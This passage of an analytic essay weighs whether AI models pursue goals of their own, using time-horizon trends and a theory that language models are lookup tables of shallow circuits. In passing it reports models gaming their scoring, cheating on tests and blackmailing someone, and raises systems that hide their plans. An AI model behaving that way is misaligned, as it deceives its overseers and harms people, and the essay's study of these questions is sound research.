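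GPT-4, the usual example in the 2023 exchange, had a time horizon of about four minutes, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The best models reached about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), including uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

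This growth supports Soares less than it seems to. A model that completes a day-long task has presumably dealt with obstacles on the way, so it wants the outcome more than GPT-4 did, but this follows almost directly from Soares's definition of wanting. Each task's instructions specify the goal, so a time horizon measures success at assigned goals, and the obedient walker would do as well as one that had the same goal whatever anybody told it. The growth is equally compatible with Christiano's view. A model that kept pursuing a target when its instructions changed would be evidence against Christiano.

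Some evidence suggests that models that handle obstacles well also do better on long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. Soares would expect this, but a general improvement in ability could raise both scores without giving a model any lasting goals.

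How models improved may matter more than the length of the tasks they can complete. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning drove gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The agents of 2023 are therefore less reassuring, because people no longer supply as much of the goal-seeking by hand. The use of reinforcement learning also makes Christiano's worry about reward more relevant, though it doesn't establish that the resulting models have goals of their own.

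The time horizon also depends heavily on the range of tasks. Newsroom America says that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff didn't consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models. METR's 50% time horizon for tasks with checkable answers is much longer, at 27 hours. Neither figure shows whether the models failed because they lacked the ability or because they didn't use it. Everitt and colleagues' method could help, if somebody found a way to divide the research into parts and test each separately.

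### Are language models lookup tables of circuits?

Some people think the internal workings of language models explain why they are so capable but seem to want so little. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a post from March 2026, begins with a failed prediction. In 2019, its author would have expected systems this capable to be nearly uncontrollable, pursuing their goals ruthlessly. Current models do sometimes exploit flaws in how people score them, but developers have kept this to a level that customers accept.

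The post proposes that a language model is a huge collection of small circuits, each doing a short calculation. The circuits share neurons, and one circuit can use another's output. The model selects circuits quickly, based on features of the problem that it can detect without much step-by-step work. On this view, its behaviour comes from a very large number of fixed dispositions rather than a general ability to search for ways to reach a goal.

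Part of the case for this is an estimate of how many steps in a model must happen one after another. Even the largest matrix multiplications in GPT-3 add few such steps, because a machine can add 12,288 numbers in 14 rounds by adding pairs in parallel. The rest of the case comes from observing how models behave. Models that fail at a problem often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to work out a better one. When they blackmail someone or cheat on a test, they seem to be taking an opportunity, without hiding it carefully or making it part of a larger plan. These observations are suggestive, but a person in a hurry behaves in much the same way, and the evidence would miss a system that did hide its plans.

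Harwood's bound can rule out a program that stores every answer separately, as an ordinary lookup table does. It can't rule out a store of circuits, because each circuit can handle many inputs. Simple parts can also do things together that none does alone. As one reader pointed out, even circuits as simple as logic gates could make up any program. Somebody could build the learner entirely from gates that never change how they respond, and it would still correct its steps when its controls were reversed.

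Much of the disagreement in the replies was about memory. The post treats each new token as a bottleneck because it carries only about ten bits from one round of calculation to the next. Several readers replied that a model can also read its own internal states from earlier layers at earlier positions, which gives it far more than ten bits. Others pointed out that people also have limited short-term memory and mostly rely on quick heuristics. The author answered that people seem able to keep much more in mind while they reason. The author also admits in the post that long written reasoning, which lets a model do many more sequential steps, complicates the theory and might make the whole argument irrelevant.

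If a model is a collection of separate circuits, as the theory claims, training could strengthen the good ones and weaken or delete the rest. The author guesses, very speculatively, that a model with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, few enough that developers might be able to check almost all of them. But a reader asked what it would mean for a circuit that does addition to be aligned. A harmful tendency could come from how harmless circuits work together, so checking each one separately might not find it.

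*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a claim about behaviour that is easier to test. It holds that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. One test is to compare chess with "chmess", a version with slightly different rules. If a model's play collapsed under the new rules and a person's did not, that would be evidence that the model had learned fixed dispositions for ordinary chess. But the theory needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeds. Otherwise, when a model proves a new theorem, whose proof can't have been in its training data, a defender could always say that the data contained similar proofs.
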